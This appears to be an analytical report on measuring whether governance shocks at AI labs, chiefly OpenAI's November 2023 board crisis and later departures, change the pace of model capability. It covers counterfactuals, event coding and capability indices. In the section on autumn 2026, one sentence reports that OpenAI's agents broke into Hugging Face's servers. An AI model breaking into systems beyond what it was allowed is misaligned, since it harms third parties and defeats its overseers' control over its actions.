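# Measuring whether governance shocks at AI labs change the pace of AI capability

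## The question and the case that raised it

A governance shock at an AI lab is an abrupt change, with a clear date, in who controls the lab, who does its safety work, or what rules bind its development. Examples include a board dismissing a chief executive, a group of safety researchers resigning, and a government suspending a model. Commentators usually start arguing within hours over whether the lab's progress will slow down, speed up or pass to a competitor. Economists have methods for estimating how a single dated event affected one organisation, even though nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Those methods work best with many comparable organisations and long records, but there are few comparable AI labs and their records are short.

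The best-known case is OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, was controlled by a nonprofit's board when, on Friday 17 November 2023, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. It also announced that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, would no longer be chairman, and he quit in protest. The four remaining directors were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

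On 19 November, after two days, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team (Microsoft, 2023). By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023). *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) includes among the signatories both Murati and Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman.

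Late on Tuesday the 21st, the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reported. D'Angelo kept a seat on the new initial board, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost theirs.

Testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that employees' threat to leave the company was serious. Toner told the court that Microsoft's offer had made the threat much more credible, California Insider reported. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft took no more than 24 hours to finish the legal work for a subsidiary to receive the employees, and it put the possible cost at nearly $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. The transfer never took place. On 29 November Altman told staff, in a message that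 OpenAI published, that the company had not lost a single employee, and he described the episode as "a wonderfully focusing time". Altman was not a neutral witness, and twelve days is too soon to know how a crisis has affected a research programme.

### What an effect would be

The exact question is this: how did OpenAI's later models differ from those it would have built without the crisis? In symbols,

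effect(*t*) = *Y*(*t*) − *Y*⁰(*t*)

Here *Y*(*t*) is the measured ability of the lab's best model at date *t*, and *Y*⁰(*t*) is the ability its best model would have had then if the shock had not occurred. Statisticians call *Y*⁰ the counterfactual and the difference between *Y* and *Y*⁰ the treatment effect. Outsiders can look up *Y*, at least roughly, once a lab releases its models, but nobody can observe *Y*⁰. Every claim about what the crisis did to OpenAI is therefore partly a claim about *Y*⁰, even if only implicitly.

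OpenAI's continued release of better models does not show that the crisis had no effect, though people often argue that it does. In an invented example, a lab's best model scores 100 on the day of a shock and 110 a year later, but would have scored 113 without the shock. The shock lowered the score by 3 points, which is a delay of a little under three months at the undisturbed pace of 13 points a year. An observer who knows only that the score rose from 100 to 110 cannot tell whether the shock slowed the lab, helped it or had no effect. Likewise, a slowdown after a lab loses its chief executive does not show that the loss caused it, because the lab may have been about to slow down anyway.

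A smooth trend does not help either. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a "time horizon" from the evaluator METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes half the time. One can fit a line through the seven systems, but Costa points out that its smoothness does not show whether computation, algorithms, data or a change in the testing procedure moved the scores. If the record cannot separate those causes, inspecting it is unlikely to isolate the effect of a change of leadership.

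It also matters what "without the crisis" means. The alternative history could be one in which the board never dismissed Altman, or one in which it dismissed him and held firm. Anyone making a forecast on 20 November, with Shear in charge and nearly the whole staff threatening to leave, could reasonably have had the second in mind, but it did not happen. OpenAI went through a dismissal, a revolt, a return and a new board, so the natural comparison is with a company that had none of these. The effect then includes whatever the new directors went on to do differently, and the five days of confusion may have been the least important part of it.

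### How a shock could reach capability

A change in the boardroom can affect a model only by changing something that goes into building or releasing it, and that takes time. The pipeline lag is the time between a research or staffing decision and the release of the model it affects. The table lists six channels and the direction each should push the lab's own capability. The lags are rough judgements rather than measurements.

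| Channel | Expected sign for the lab | Pipeline lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lost decision time | Negative | Days to weeks |
| Departures of staff | Negative | Months to years |
| Reallocated computing power | Positive or negative | Months |
| Release checks | Positive if looser, negative if tighter | Weeks to months |
| Changed funding | Positive or negative | A year or more |
| Staff strengthening rivals | None directly; positive for the rivals | Months to years |

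In 2023, the clearest evidence was of lost decision time. Altman had promised that the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, would open in November, but OpenAI delayed it to the following year. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Chaos Delays GPT Store to 2024* quotes a company email explaining that "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy". The cause is uncertain, though. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024* (2023), carrying a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI was still improving the product in response to customers. The store was also built on existing models, so its delay does not show that work on new models slowed, and a training run already under way can continue for a week without a settled chief executive.

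Departures affect capability slowly, because the people who leave would mostly have contributed to models that are still a year or two away. There were hardly any lasting departures during the crisis itself. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, left but came back. Later departures are harder to judge, since people leave AI labs all the time. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) puts the average stay at OpenAI at about three to four years for the group that founded Thinking Machines Lab and between two and four years for Anthropic's founders. Only resignations beyond normal turnover count towards the effect of a shock, and a list of prominent people who left afterwards does not show which resignations those were.

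Computing power and money are closely linked. Asked at the 2026 trial whether the technology could have become powerful without large amounts of capital, Sutskever replied, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A shock that frightens investors should therefore lower capability, but only after the time it would have taken to build data centres and train models in them. Reallocation can act sooner, since new leaders can move existing chips between safety research, products and the training of larger models. Computing power can also be reallocated between companies. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and so diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. If Altman's group had moved to Microsoft,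 some of those resources would presumably have followed it. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this happen, because 19 of the 27 closed systems in Costa's audit have no public estimate of training computation.

Release checks differ from the others because they act on models that already exist. If a new board shortens safety testing by two months, the public sees a stronger model two months earlier, and the lab's measured capability rises even though its researchers have discovered nothing new. Tighter checks have the opposite effect. The direction of the effect depends on who wins the dispute, so a governance shock does not necessarily slow a lab down.

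The last row of the table concerns other labs. When OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported. Nadella told the court that Microsoft wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI. Such moves can cause a spillover, which makes the effect of the shock harder to measure. If the comparison labs hire the people who leave, those labs no longer show what would have happened without the shock.

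A governance shock can also have opposing effects that offset each other. In another invented case, a lab loses one point because of two weeks of confusion and gains two from looser release checks. The departure of researchers has no effect at first but sets the lab back later.

| Months after the shock | Lost time | Looser checks | Departures | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
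| 18 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 30 | −1 | +2 | −4 | −3 |

At eighteen months, the lab has lost researchers and weakened its testing, and its capability is about to fall behind. An analyst who measures capability only then will report that the shock did nothing, because the effects of the two changes cancel out. The zero total correctly describes capability at that date, but it is not evidence that the lab is unchanged. Someone who cares about safety would not regard looser checks as compensation for lost staff.

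### One lab or the whole frontier

People who argue about whether a crisis "slowed AI down" may be talking about one lab's release dates, one lab's capability, or the pace of the frontier. The frontier is the highest score that any lab's released model has reached by a given date.

A release date can change without any change in capability. The GPT Store launched late, but as far as anyone can tell from outside, the delay did not affect any model's abilities. A lab that holds back a finished model for two months will look weaker until it releases the model and then catch up, but a release will not make up for weaker research.

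Another invented example shows how a shock's effect on a lab can differ from its effect on the frontier. Suppose that without a shock, lab A would reach 110 next year and lab B 108. The shock drives some of A's researchers to B, so A reaches only 106 and B reaches 110. The effect is −4 on A and +2 on B, but the frontier is 110 either way. If those researchers had retired instead, B would have reached 108 and taken the lead, so the frontier would have fallen by two points, half of A's loss. A shock at a lab well behind the leader may not affect the frontier at all.

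Something like this nearly happened at OpenAI. If most of its staff had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI's own progress would very likely have stalled. But Microsoft would have employed the same people, and it already held rights to OpenAI's existing technology, as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023). The move might have disrupted frontier work for some months, but it would have been wrong to read OpenAI's collapse as a collapse in AI progress.

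The same choice arises in work on safety rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common warning threshold for AI companies, which a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The paper sets the trend by fitting a line to each company's scores, and mentions using frontier models' scores instead to capture the industry-wide rate. A shock that moves talent between companies would change the company trends but might not change the industry trend.

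### What researchers have published

No published study appears to have estimated how a governance shock affects an AI lab's capability. Searches of preprints and the wider web in late 2026 found none, though they were not exhaustive and may have missed a working paper. Several related studies exist, and it is useful to see what each leaves unanswered.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this question on the movement of staff. It uses about 535 million employment records to map how AI workers moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. After firms rose sharply in this network, they gained market value relative to matched firms with similar histories. This supports the idea that hiring from well-placed competitors has some value. But the study doesn't measure the ability of models, and it examines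 changes in hiring rather than in who controls a firm.

In *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, Terada (2025) also used share prices as the outcome, looking for unusual returns at five large technology companies around OpenAI's product launches, investments and partnerships. The release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on any of the five. Deals that built OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's and Apple's products did raise the share price of the company involved. Terada does not list dismissals or boardroom disputes among the kinds of event studied.

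*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) starts from an abrupt change in the rules. A US export control directive took Anthropic's model Fable 5 away from all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The study compares software developers who had been using the model with developers who never had. It explicitly assumes that, without the suspension, the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted would have moved in the same way in both groups. A study of OpenAI's crisis would need to defend a similar assumption. However, this study measures the work of a model's users, not the progress of its maker, and its design relies on having enough developers whom the suspension did not affect. Li and colleagues had 3,329 firms for their main estimates of company value, whereas a study of OpenAI would have only a handful of rival labs, some of which were trying to hire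 its staff.

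## Choosing and dating the shocks

The results of a study of governance shocks depend heavily on which events the analyst counts and which day the analyst assigns to each. Either choice can create an apparent effect where none exists.

Suppose twenty research leaders leave AI labs over several years, and none of the departures makes any difference. By chance, ten of the labs then have a slower year than usual and ten have a faster one. Commentators remember the ten slow cases because they make a better story, so an analyst who builds a list from press coverage will find a slowdown after every departure on it. An analyst can avoid this bias by writing the rule for including events before looking at any scores, and by keeping every event that satisfies it, including the forgotten ones.

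### A rule for inclusion

A workable rule for AI labs might admit an event if the lab had already released a leading model, if reports from the time fix the date to within a few days, and if at least one of these things happened:

- the lab's chief executive, its second-ranking executive or most of its board changed;
- the company merged or regrouped its research divisions;
- the person who ran its research, its main model or its main safety team left;
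- three or more safety staff left together;
- a government ordered the lab to stop offering or developing a model.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and someone could defend four safety staff instead of three. It matters more that the thresholds do not depend on how the lab's models performed afterwards.

This rule narrowly excludes some widely publicized resignations. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew 104 million views, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), but Coxon was one researcher and worked on pretraining, the large first stage of building a model, rather than on safety. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards, had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*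 (The News International, 2026), but did not run research or a main safety team.

The rule also misses gradual losses of staff. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI and that only about 16 remained. That is a loss of about 47%, but Kokotajlo described people giving up one at a time over several months. The founders of Musk's xAI also left one at a time, some of them more than a year apart. Losing half a team this way may hurt a lab more than a famous resignation does, but it gives the shock no clear start date.

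### Two dates and a size

Each event needs both the date insiders learned of it and the date the public did. A study of share prices needs the public date because investors can react only to what they know. Researchers may start losing time or handing over their work as soon as they hear, so a study of capability needs the date insiders learned of the event.

The departures that led to Anthropic's founding show the gap. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a new project with a handful of colleagues. According to the post, employees had heard the news at a meeting earlier that month. A forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, names ten other people who left around that time, at least one of them for an unrelated project, and cites LinkedIn profiles that date individual exits to December, January and February.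 A single table entry for this shock therefore covers about three months of departures.

Even recent events can be misdated. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* carried OpenAI's confirmation on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, dates the firings to the same day. But on 9 October the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had said that day it had fired them (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A coder who relied only on the AP report would wrongly place the firings after Robinson's essay explaining his resignation, which appeared on 3 October.

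Even time zones can affect the date assigned to a shock. Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Google's Gemini models, announced a move to OpenAI in June 2026. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, reported it from Johannesburg at 10.40 a.m. on 18 June, which was 1.40 a.m. in California, so the announcement may well date from the 17th there. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said on the 19th that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, puts the gap between the two announcements at one day, while a Chinese trade article, 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), puts it at 48 hours. This difference could change which trading day is used to measure the effect on Google's share price.

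Labs don't announce some changes when they happen, so those changes have no public date at the time. OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry as head of Preparedness, its team for tracking catastrophic risks, in July 2024 without announcing it, and outsiders learned of it from the press, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Any list built from public sources will undercount such changes, probably more so at labs that get less coverage than OpenAI.

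A week's error in dating a shock hardly matters for capability because of the pipeline lag, but dating it three months late puts three months of disruption into the "before" period and makes the effect look smaller.

The analyst also needs to measure the size of each shock, or the loss of one researcher will count as much as the loss of a board. Two simple measures are the number of days without a settled chief executive and the share of research leaders lost. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 scores five days on the first measure and close to zero on the second. In September 2024, OpenAI lost two of its most senior research leaders and a vice-president, but Altman's tenure was not interrupted. The share is hard to calculate because labs do not publish lists of their research leaders. Founders are easier to count. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming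 to run OpenAI teams* that only three of OpenAI's original 11 remained by September 2024, but the other eight had left over nearly nine years rather than all at once.

Headcounts also give everyone equal weight, although the companies clearly value some people more than others. Google paid about $2.7 billion in the deal that brought Shazeer back from the start-up Character.AI, 钛媒体 reports, though the money also bought a licence to the start-up's technology.

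### What can spoil an event

Three things can make a well-dated event useless as evidence.

Anticipation means that people expected the event and adjusted before it happened. Most methods assume that this doesn't occur. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (2024), a paper on separating the effects of several events, states the assumption that an event has no effect before it occurs. If a departing research chief spends the summer handing over projects, part of the damage happens before the announcement, and the estimate will leave it out.

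Reverse causation means that the lab's progress caused the departure. Companies do dismiss leaders for poor results. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) compared four datasets of American chief executives. In all four, dismissals were more common after weak share performance, though the correlations were small, between −0.07 and −0.13.

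At AI labs, departures that follow a finished project may be a bigger problem than those that follow a failing one. Sutskever announced his exit on 14 May 2024, one day after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-4o. The September 2024 departures came 13 days after the release of another model, o1-preview. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported that OpenAI's second-ranking executive, Fidji Simo, told staff of a planned exit in July 2026, on the day GPT-5.6 came out. If people wait for a launch before they leave, the lab's best score has just jumped, and it would probably have remained flat for some months even if they had stayed. A simple before-and-after comparison will then show a slowdown even if the departure had no effect. OpenAI releases models so often that some of these coincidences may be luck, but the analyst has to check for them.

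A shock is bundled if the lab's money, computing power or strategy changed at about the same time. McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, consider the absence of other events perhaps the most critical assumption in studies of share prices. They reviewed 29 studies, some with windows reaching 90 days either side of the event, and complained that many with long windows did not report whether they had checked for other events. Other news can also coincide with the event systematically. *A Note on Event Studies in Finance and Management Research* (2016) replicated two studies of how share prices respond to company name changes, and showed that other news arriving with the name change had an important influence on the findings. A capability study needs a window of a year or more, and every leading AI lab raises money, buys chips or changes its plans in that time.

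### Coding the events

Someone has to judge how badly each of these problems affects each event, and such judgements can vary considerably. Gentry and colleagues had raters sort 4,141 departures of chief executives into eight categories, using news reports and company filings. An independent coder who repeated 200 of the cases got the same results 87% of the time. Agreement between research teams was much lower, with correlations between four datasets' codings of dismissal ranging from 0.43 to 0.62.

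One reason was that some researchers counted a departure as voluntary if the executive kept a seat on the board. Donald Peterson stayed on as chairman of the telecoms company Avaya for two months after stepping down as chief executive in 2006, so his exit is listed as voluntary in one dataset, even though Avaya had just reported quarterly profit of $44 million, down from $194 million a year earlier. AI labs also use warm letters and advisory posts to make departures look friendlier, and a coder should give these little weight.

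Gentry and colleagues published the sources behind every code, which lets others dispute the coding. Where accounts of a departure changed over time, they used the latest, which is sensible for finding out why someone left. To judge whether a departure was anticipated, however, the coder should use only what people had said by the day it happened, because almost every resignation looks inevitable in hindsight.

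The table gives illustrative codes for twelve events. "Low" means published accounts show little or no sign of the problem, "Medium" means they show some sign, and "High" means they show a clear sign. Private labs file far fewer public documents than listed companies, so a "Low" is only weak evidence that the problem is absent. Asterisks mark the two near misses.

| Public learned | Insiders knew | Event | Anticipation | Reverse causation | Bundling |
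|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Dec 2020 | Earlier in December | OpenAI loses Amodei and about ten others, most of them to Anthropic | Medium | Medium | High |
| 20 Apr 2023 | Not known | Google merges Google Brain with DeepMind | Medium | High | High |
| 17 Nov 2023 | Directors, beforehand | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | Low | Low | Medium |
| 14 May 2024 | Not known | OpenAI loses Sutskever, then Leike, and dissolves their Superalignment team | High | Medium | Medium |
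| 25 Sept 2024 | That morning (Altman) | OpenAI loses Murati, McGrew and Zoph | Medium | Medium | High |
| 30 June 2025 | Earlier in June | Meta regroups its AI teams as Meta Superintelligence Labs | High | High | High |
| 12 June 2026 | Not known | A US directive withdraws Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 17–19 June 2026 | Not known | Google loses Shazeer and Jumper | Low | Medium | Low |
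| July 2026 | Not known | OpenAI's Simo announces exit through illness | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 8 Sept 2026* | Not known | Anthropic loses Coxon | Low | Low | Medium |
| 1 Oct 2026 | During an internal inquiry | OpenAI fires three safety researchers | Low | Medium | High |
| 3 Oct 2026* | Not known | OpenAI loses Robinson | Medium | Medium | High |

The table holds 36 codes, so about five would change if a second coder agreed with 87% of them. It covers only a selection of shocks, so it should not be used to calculate averages. Applying the rule in full would also mean considering xAI's absorption into SpaceX in February 2026, departures from Alibaba's Qwen team, and the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic within one week that same February. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes the safety researchers' departures.

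The two reorganisations do badly on every criterion. Google merged its research divisions a few months after ChatGPT had put it under competitive pressure, and Meta regrouped its teams after a disappointing model, Llama 4, while spending heavily on new researchers. Companies reorganise because they are unhappy with their progress, so an outsider can learn little about a reorganisation's effect from a later improvement or decline.

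Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Leike left within hours of Sutskever's exit. Sutskever's exit gets a "High" for anticipation because he took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier.

The Google departures look better. Reuters called Jumper's a "surprise departure" (Singh (2026), in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). But within weeks Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in Platformer, judged that the best OpenAI and Anthropic models had pulled far ahead of everyone else's. Any researchers who saw this coming had a reason to leave, so reverse causation gets a "Medium".

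The autumn 2026 events at OpenAI took place during a wider safety crisis. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said the company fired him over how he communicated with the outside evaluator investigating the break-in. OpenAI denied that safety concerns were the reason for the firings. The News International also mentions a pause in training at OpenAI, which would delay later models whether or not the three researchers had stayed.

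### September 2024 worked through

The departures of 25 September 2024 are a good test of the codes because they look at first like a clean shock. Chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, all resigned.

Medium seems the right rating for how far people anticipated Murati's departure. Altman told staff that she had informed him that morning, and he admitted that the change was abrupt, which suggests low anticipation. But two co-founders had already left, Sutskever in May and John Schulman later for Anthropic, and Brockman was on leave until the end of the year. Although outsiders could not have predicted the date, another senior exit was quite possible. Murati must also have known before that morning, and no public record shows whether she had already begun handing over her work.

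On reverse causation, nothing published suggests that a major project had failed before the departures, but OpenAI had just released o1-preview. An analyst can allow for this by comparing the months after the departures with the months after OpenAI's earlier launches, rather than with the months before o1-preview. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has had few similar launches.

Murati's resignation fails as a test case because it was bundled with other changes. Hetzner reports that OpenAI was also planning to free itself from its nonprofit's control and seeking new capital at a valuation of $150 billion. New capital and the loss of research leaders act with similar lags, so timing cannot separate their effects. In the same month xAI, a comparison lab, completed a purchase of 100,000 Nvidia processors, with ten times the computing power it had needed for its previous model. If OpenAI's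 lead over xAI then shrank, the processors would explain it as well as the resignation would.

An estimate that starts from this date therefore measures the combined effect of lost leaders, new money and a new corporate structure, relative to rivals that were also growing fast. It might still be useful, but it cannot show whether losing Murati slowed OpenAI down.

### Overlapping windows

OpenAI's events are also close enough together that their 12-month windows overlap. Sutskever's exit came 179 days after Altman's dismissal, and Murati's came 134 days after that, so a 12-month window that opens on 17 November 2023 contains both exits. A 12-month window after Simo's announcement contains the October 2026 firings and Robinson's resignation. Murati's exit in September 2024 is the only OpenAI event since the crisis for which the table lists no other OpenAI event in the following year, but the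 year before it includes Altman's dismissal and Sutskever's exit.

If the effects simply add up, then a year after the crisis

total effect = *e*₁(12) + *e*₂(6) + *e*₃(2)

where *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are the effects of the crisis, the May departures and the September departures, and the numbers in brackets are the approximate months since each. The analyst has at best one estimate, of the total. If it is −3 points, the crisis may have cost three points and the departures nothing, or the crisis may have added one point and the May departures cost four. The data fit both accounts equally well.

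Statisticians have worked on this problem for larger groups. *Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a second event always follows a first. *First as Tragedy?* (2026) deals with events that recur. It uses units that have had the earlier events but not yet the latest one to estimate how the earlier effects would have grown, then subtracts that growth from the outcomes of the units that had the latest one. Applying this to OpenAI would require another lab that went through a similar board crisis and then kept its chief scientist, and no such lab exists.

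The method also assumes that, once the analyst has adjusted for known differences, the growth of the earlier effects is unrelated to which units later have another event. That is doubtful here because the crisis may have caused the later departures. Kokotajlo told Fortune that the removal of three safety-minded directors in November 2023 "sort of sealed the deal", though his worries about OpenAI's culture had started earlier. One person's recollection is not enough to establish whether the board's defeat drove safety staff out. If it did, their departure is part of the crisis's effect on OpenAI, and subtracting it would remove some of what the analyst wants to measure. If they would have left anyway, failing to subtract it would overstate the crisis's effect.

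The more defensible choice is to treat everything from November 2023 to September 2024 as one sequence and estimate its total effect. *First as Tragedy?* shows that estimating such a total requires only the assumptions common in studies of single events. The result is less specific, because it covers about ten months of turmoil rather than five days.

Finding undisturbed rivals is also difficult. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* compares units that have had the event of interest with units that have had neither that event nor the confounding one. Google, Anthropic and Meta each had an event of their own in the sixteen months before October 2026. Some of these events affected two labs at once, as when Google lost a research leader, Shazeer, to OpenAI.

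### How close any event comes to chance

The ideal shock would hit a lab at random. Economists study sudden deaths because they come close to this. Nobody expects them, a firm's prospects seldom cause them, and boards cannot time them to coincide with fundraising. But they are rare. Gentry and colleagues coded 4,141 departures, of which 48 were deaths and 69 were exits through illness, together under 3%, compared with 1,023 dismissals.

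None of the twelve AI events meets that standard. Simo's exit comes closest on cause, since the stated reason was a worsening chronic illness. But colleagues may anticipate an exit caused by chronic illness, and Platformer lists six other senior people who had already left OpenAI that year, including Zoph, who had returned in the meantime. Simo also ran OpenAI's applications business, not its research, so even a random exit would reveal little about what research leaders contribute.

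The directive against Fable 5 came from outside Anthropic, which did not choose its date. But governments are more likely to restrict strong models than weak ones, so a lab that receives such a directive may already have an unusual capability trend. The directive also stopped customers from using a finished model, but it did not necessarily stop anyone from training the next one.

Altman's dismissal is the best candidate for a shock among the events large enough to affect research. Almost nobody outside the board expected it, and the directors' stated reason was his lack of candour with them rather than the state of OpenAI's models. But the dismissal came from conflict inside the company, which could have affected research even without the dismissal. An analyst who wants a start date for OpenAI should use 17 November 2023, the day Altman was dismissed, and check whether the lab's progress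 had begun to change before then.

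## Measuring a lab's capability over time

To check whether OpenAI's progress had begun to change before 17 November 2023, an analyst needs to score its models on a scale that covers several years. No single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) can provide that scale. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some of it right and some wrong, and AI models often go from failing a benchmark to scoring nearly perfectly within a year or two.

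The most useful public measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The index merges many benchmarks into one score per model.

### How the ECI works

The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of exam questions. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

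score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* sets how steeply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model four units above it scores 98%, and a model five units above it scores 99%. The first unit adds 23 percentage points, while the fifth adds about one. Two strong models can therefore differ in ability but score almost the same on an easy benchmark, and a harder benchmark will show the difference. Results from models tested on both benchmarks make it possible to place the two on the same scale.

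Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results. They then found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore has to fix two points by convention, much as the Celsius scale does with water. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The size of an ECI point is therefore arbitrary, but the ratio between two rates of progress is meaningful because it would be the same whichever two models Epoch had chosen.

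The error bands are wide for older models. In its September 2026 table, Epoch AI gives the first GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 126.2 with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, scores 128.8, with an interval from 124.2 to 130.7. Because these intervals overlap so much, the index measures OpenAI's progress poorly in the months around the board crisis. The overlap doesn't prove that the two models were equally capable, since an error in a shared benchmark can move both scores together. Newer models have narrower bands, and the interval for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is less than four points wide.

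### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, which is easy to picture. In the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduced for an earlier analysis, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of about five minutes and GPT-5 has one of 137 minutes. But METR has tested far fewer models, on a narrower range of work, and its estimates for strong models are very uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225.

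The two measures agree well over long periods. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested it on the rest. They report that ability accounted for about 85% of the variation (*R*² = 0.85). Their line implies that the horizon doubles with roughly every 4.5 points on the ECI scale.

The ECI and METR's time horizons can disagree about one lab's progress over a single year. OpenAI's April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 1.6 points higher on the ECI than the November 2023 version, but its METR time horizon is shorter, at 6.6 minutes compared with 8.6. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that either ranking could be right, so an analyst who reports only one measure may be reporting noise.

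### Turning releases into a series

Models come out at irregular intervals and many are small, cheap versions that nobody meant to break records. To draw a line for a lab, the analyst has to decide which models count and what happens between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes four ways of preparing the data:

- keep only the models that beat every earlier release;
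- keep only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- give each day the best score reached so far, which is the running best;
- draw a straight line from each record-setting release to the next.

The last one guards against a problem with the running best, which can make a lab appear to improve faster because it releases more often. Epoch's broad conclusions about the whole frontier held under all four, but the choice matters much more when measuring one lab around one date.

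The table shows this for OpenAI, using an illustrative calculation from Epoch's September 2026 scores. It covers the 248 days from GPT-4's release to Altman's dismissal and the 248 days after the dismissal. "Numbered models" means only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

| Series | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|
| Running best | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| Running best, with straight lines between releases | +0.9 | +1.9 |
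| Numbered models, last score carried forward | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Numbered models, with straight lines between releases | +4.0 | +4.0 |

All four rows use the same scores, but depending on the row, OpenAI sped up after the crisis, stood still throughout or advanced at a steady four points every eight months. Straight-line interpolation has a flaw here because it uses a later release to fill in earlier dates. OpenAI's next record after GPT-4 came in April 2024, and interpolation moves more than half of that gain to the months before the dismissal. If the crisis had weakened the April model, the "before" period would look weaker too, and the estimated effect would shrink.

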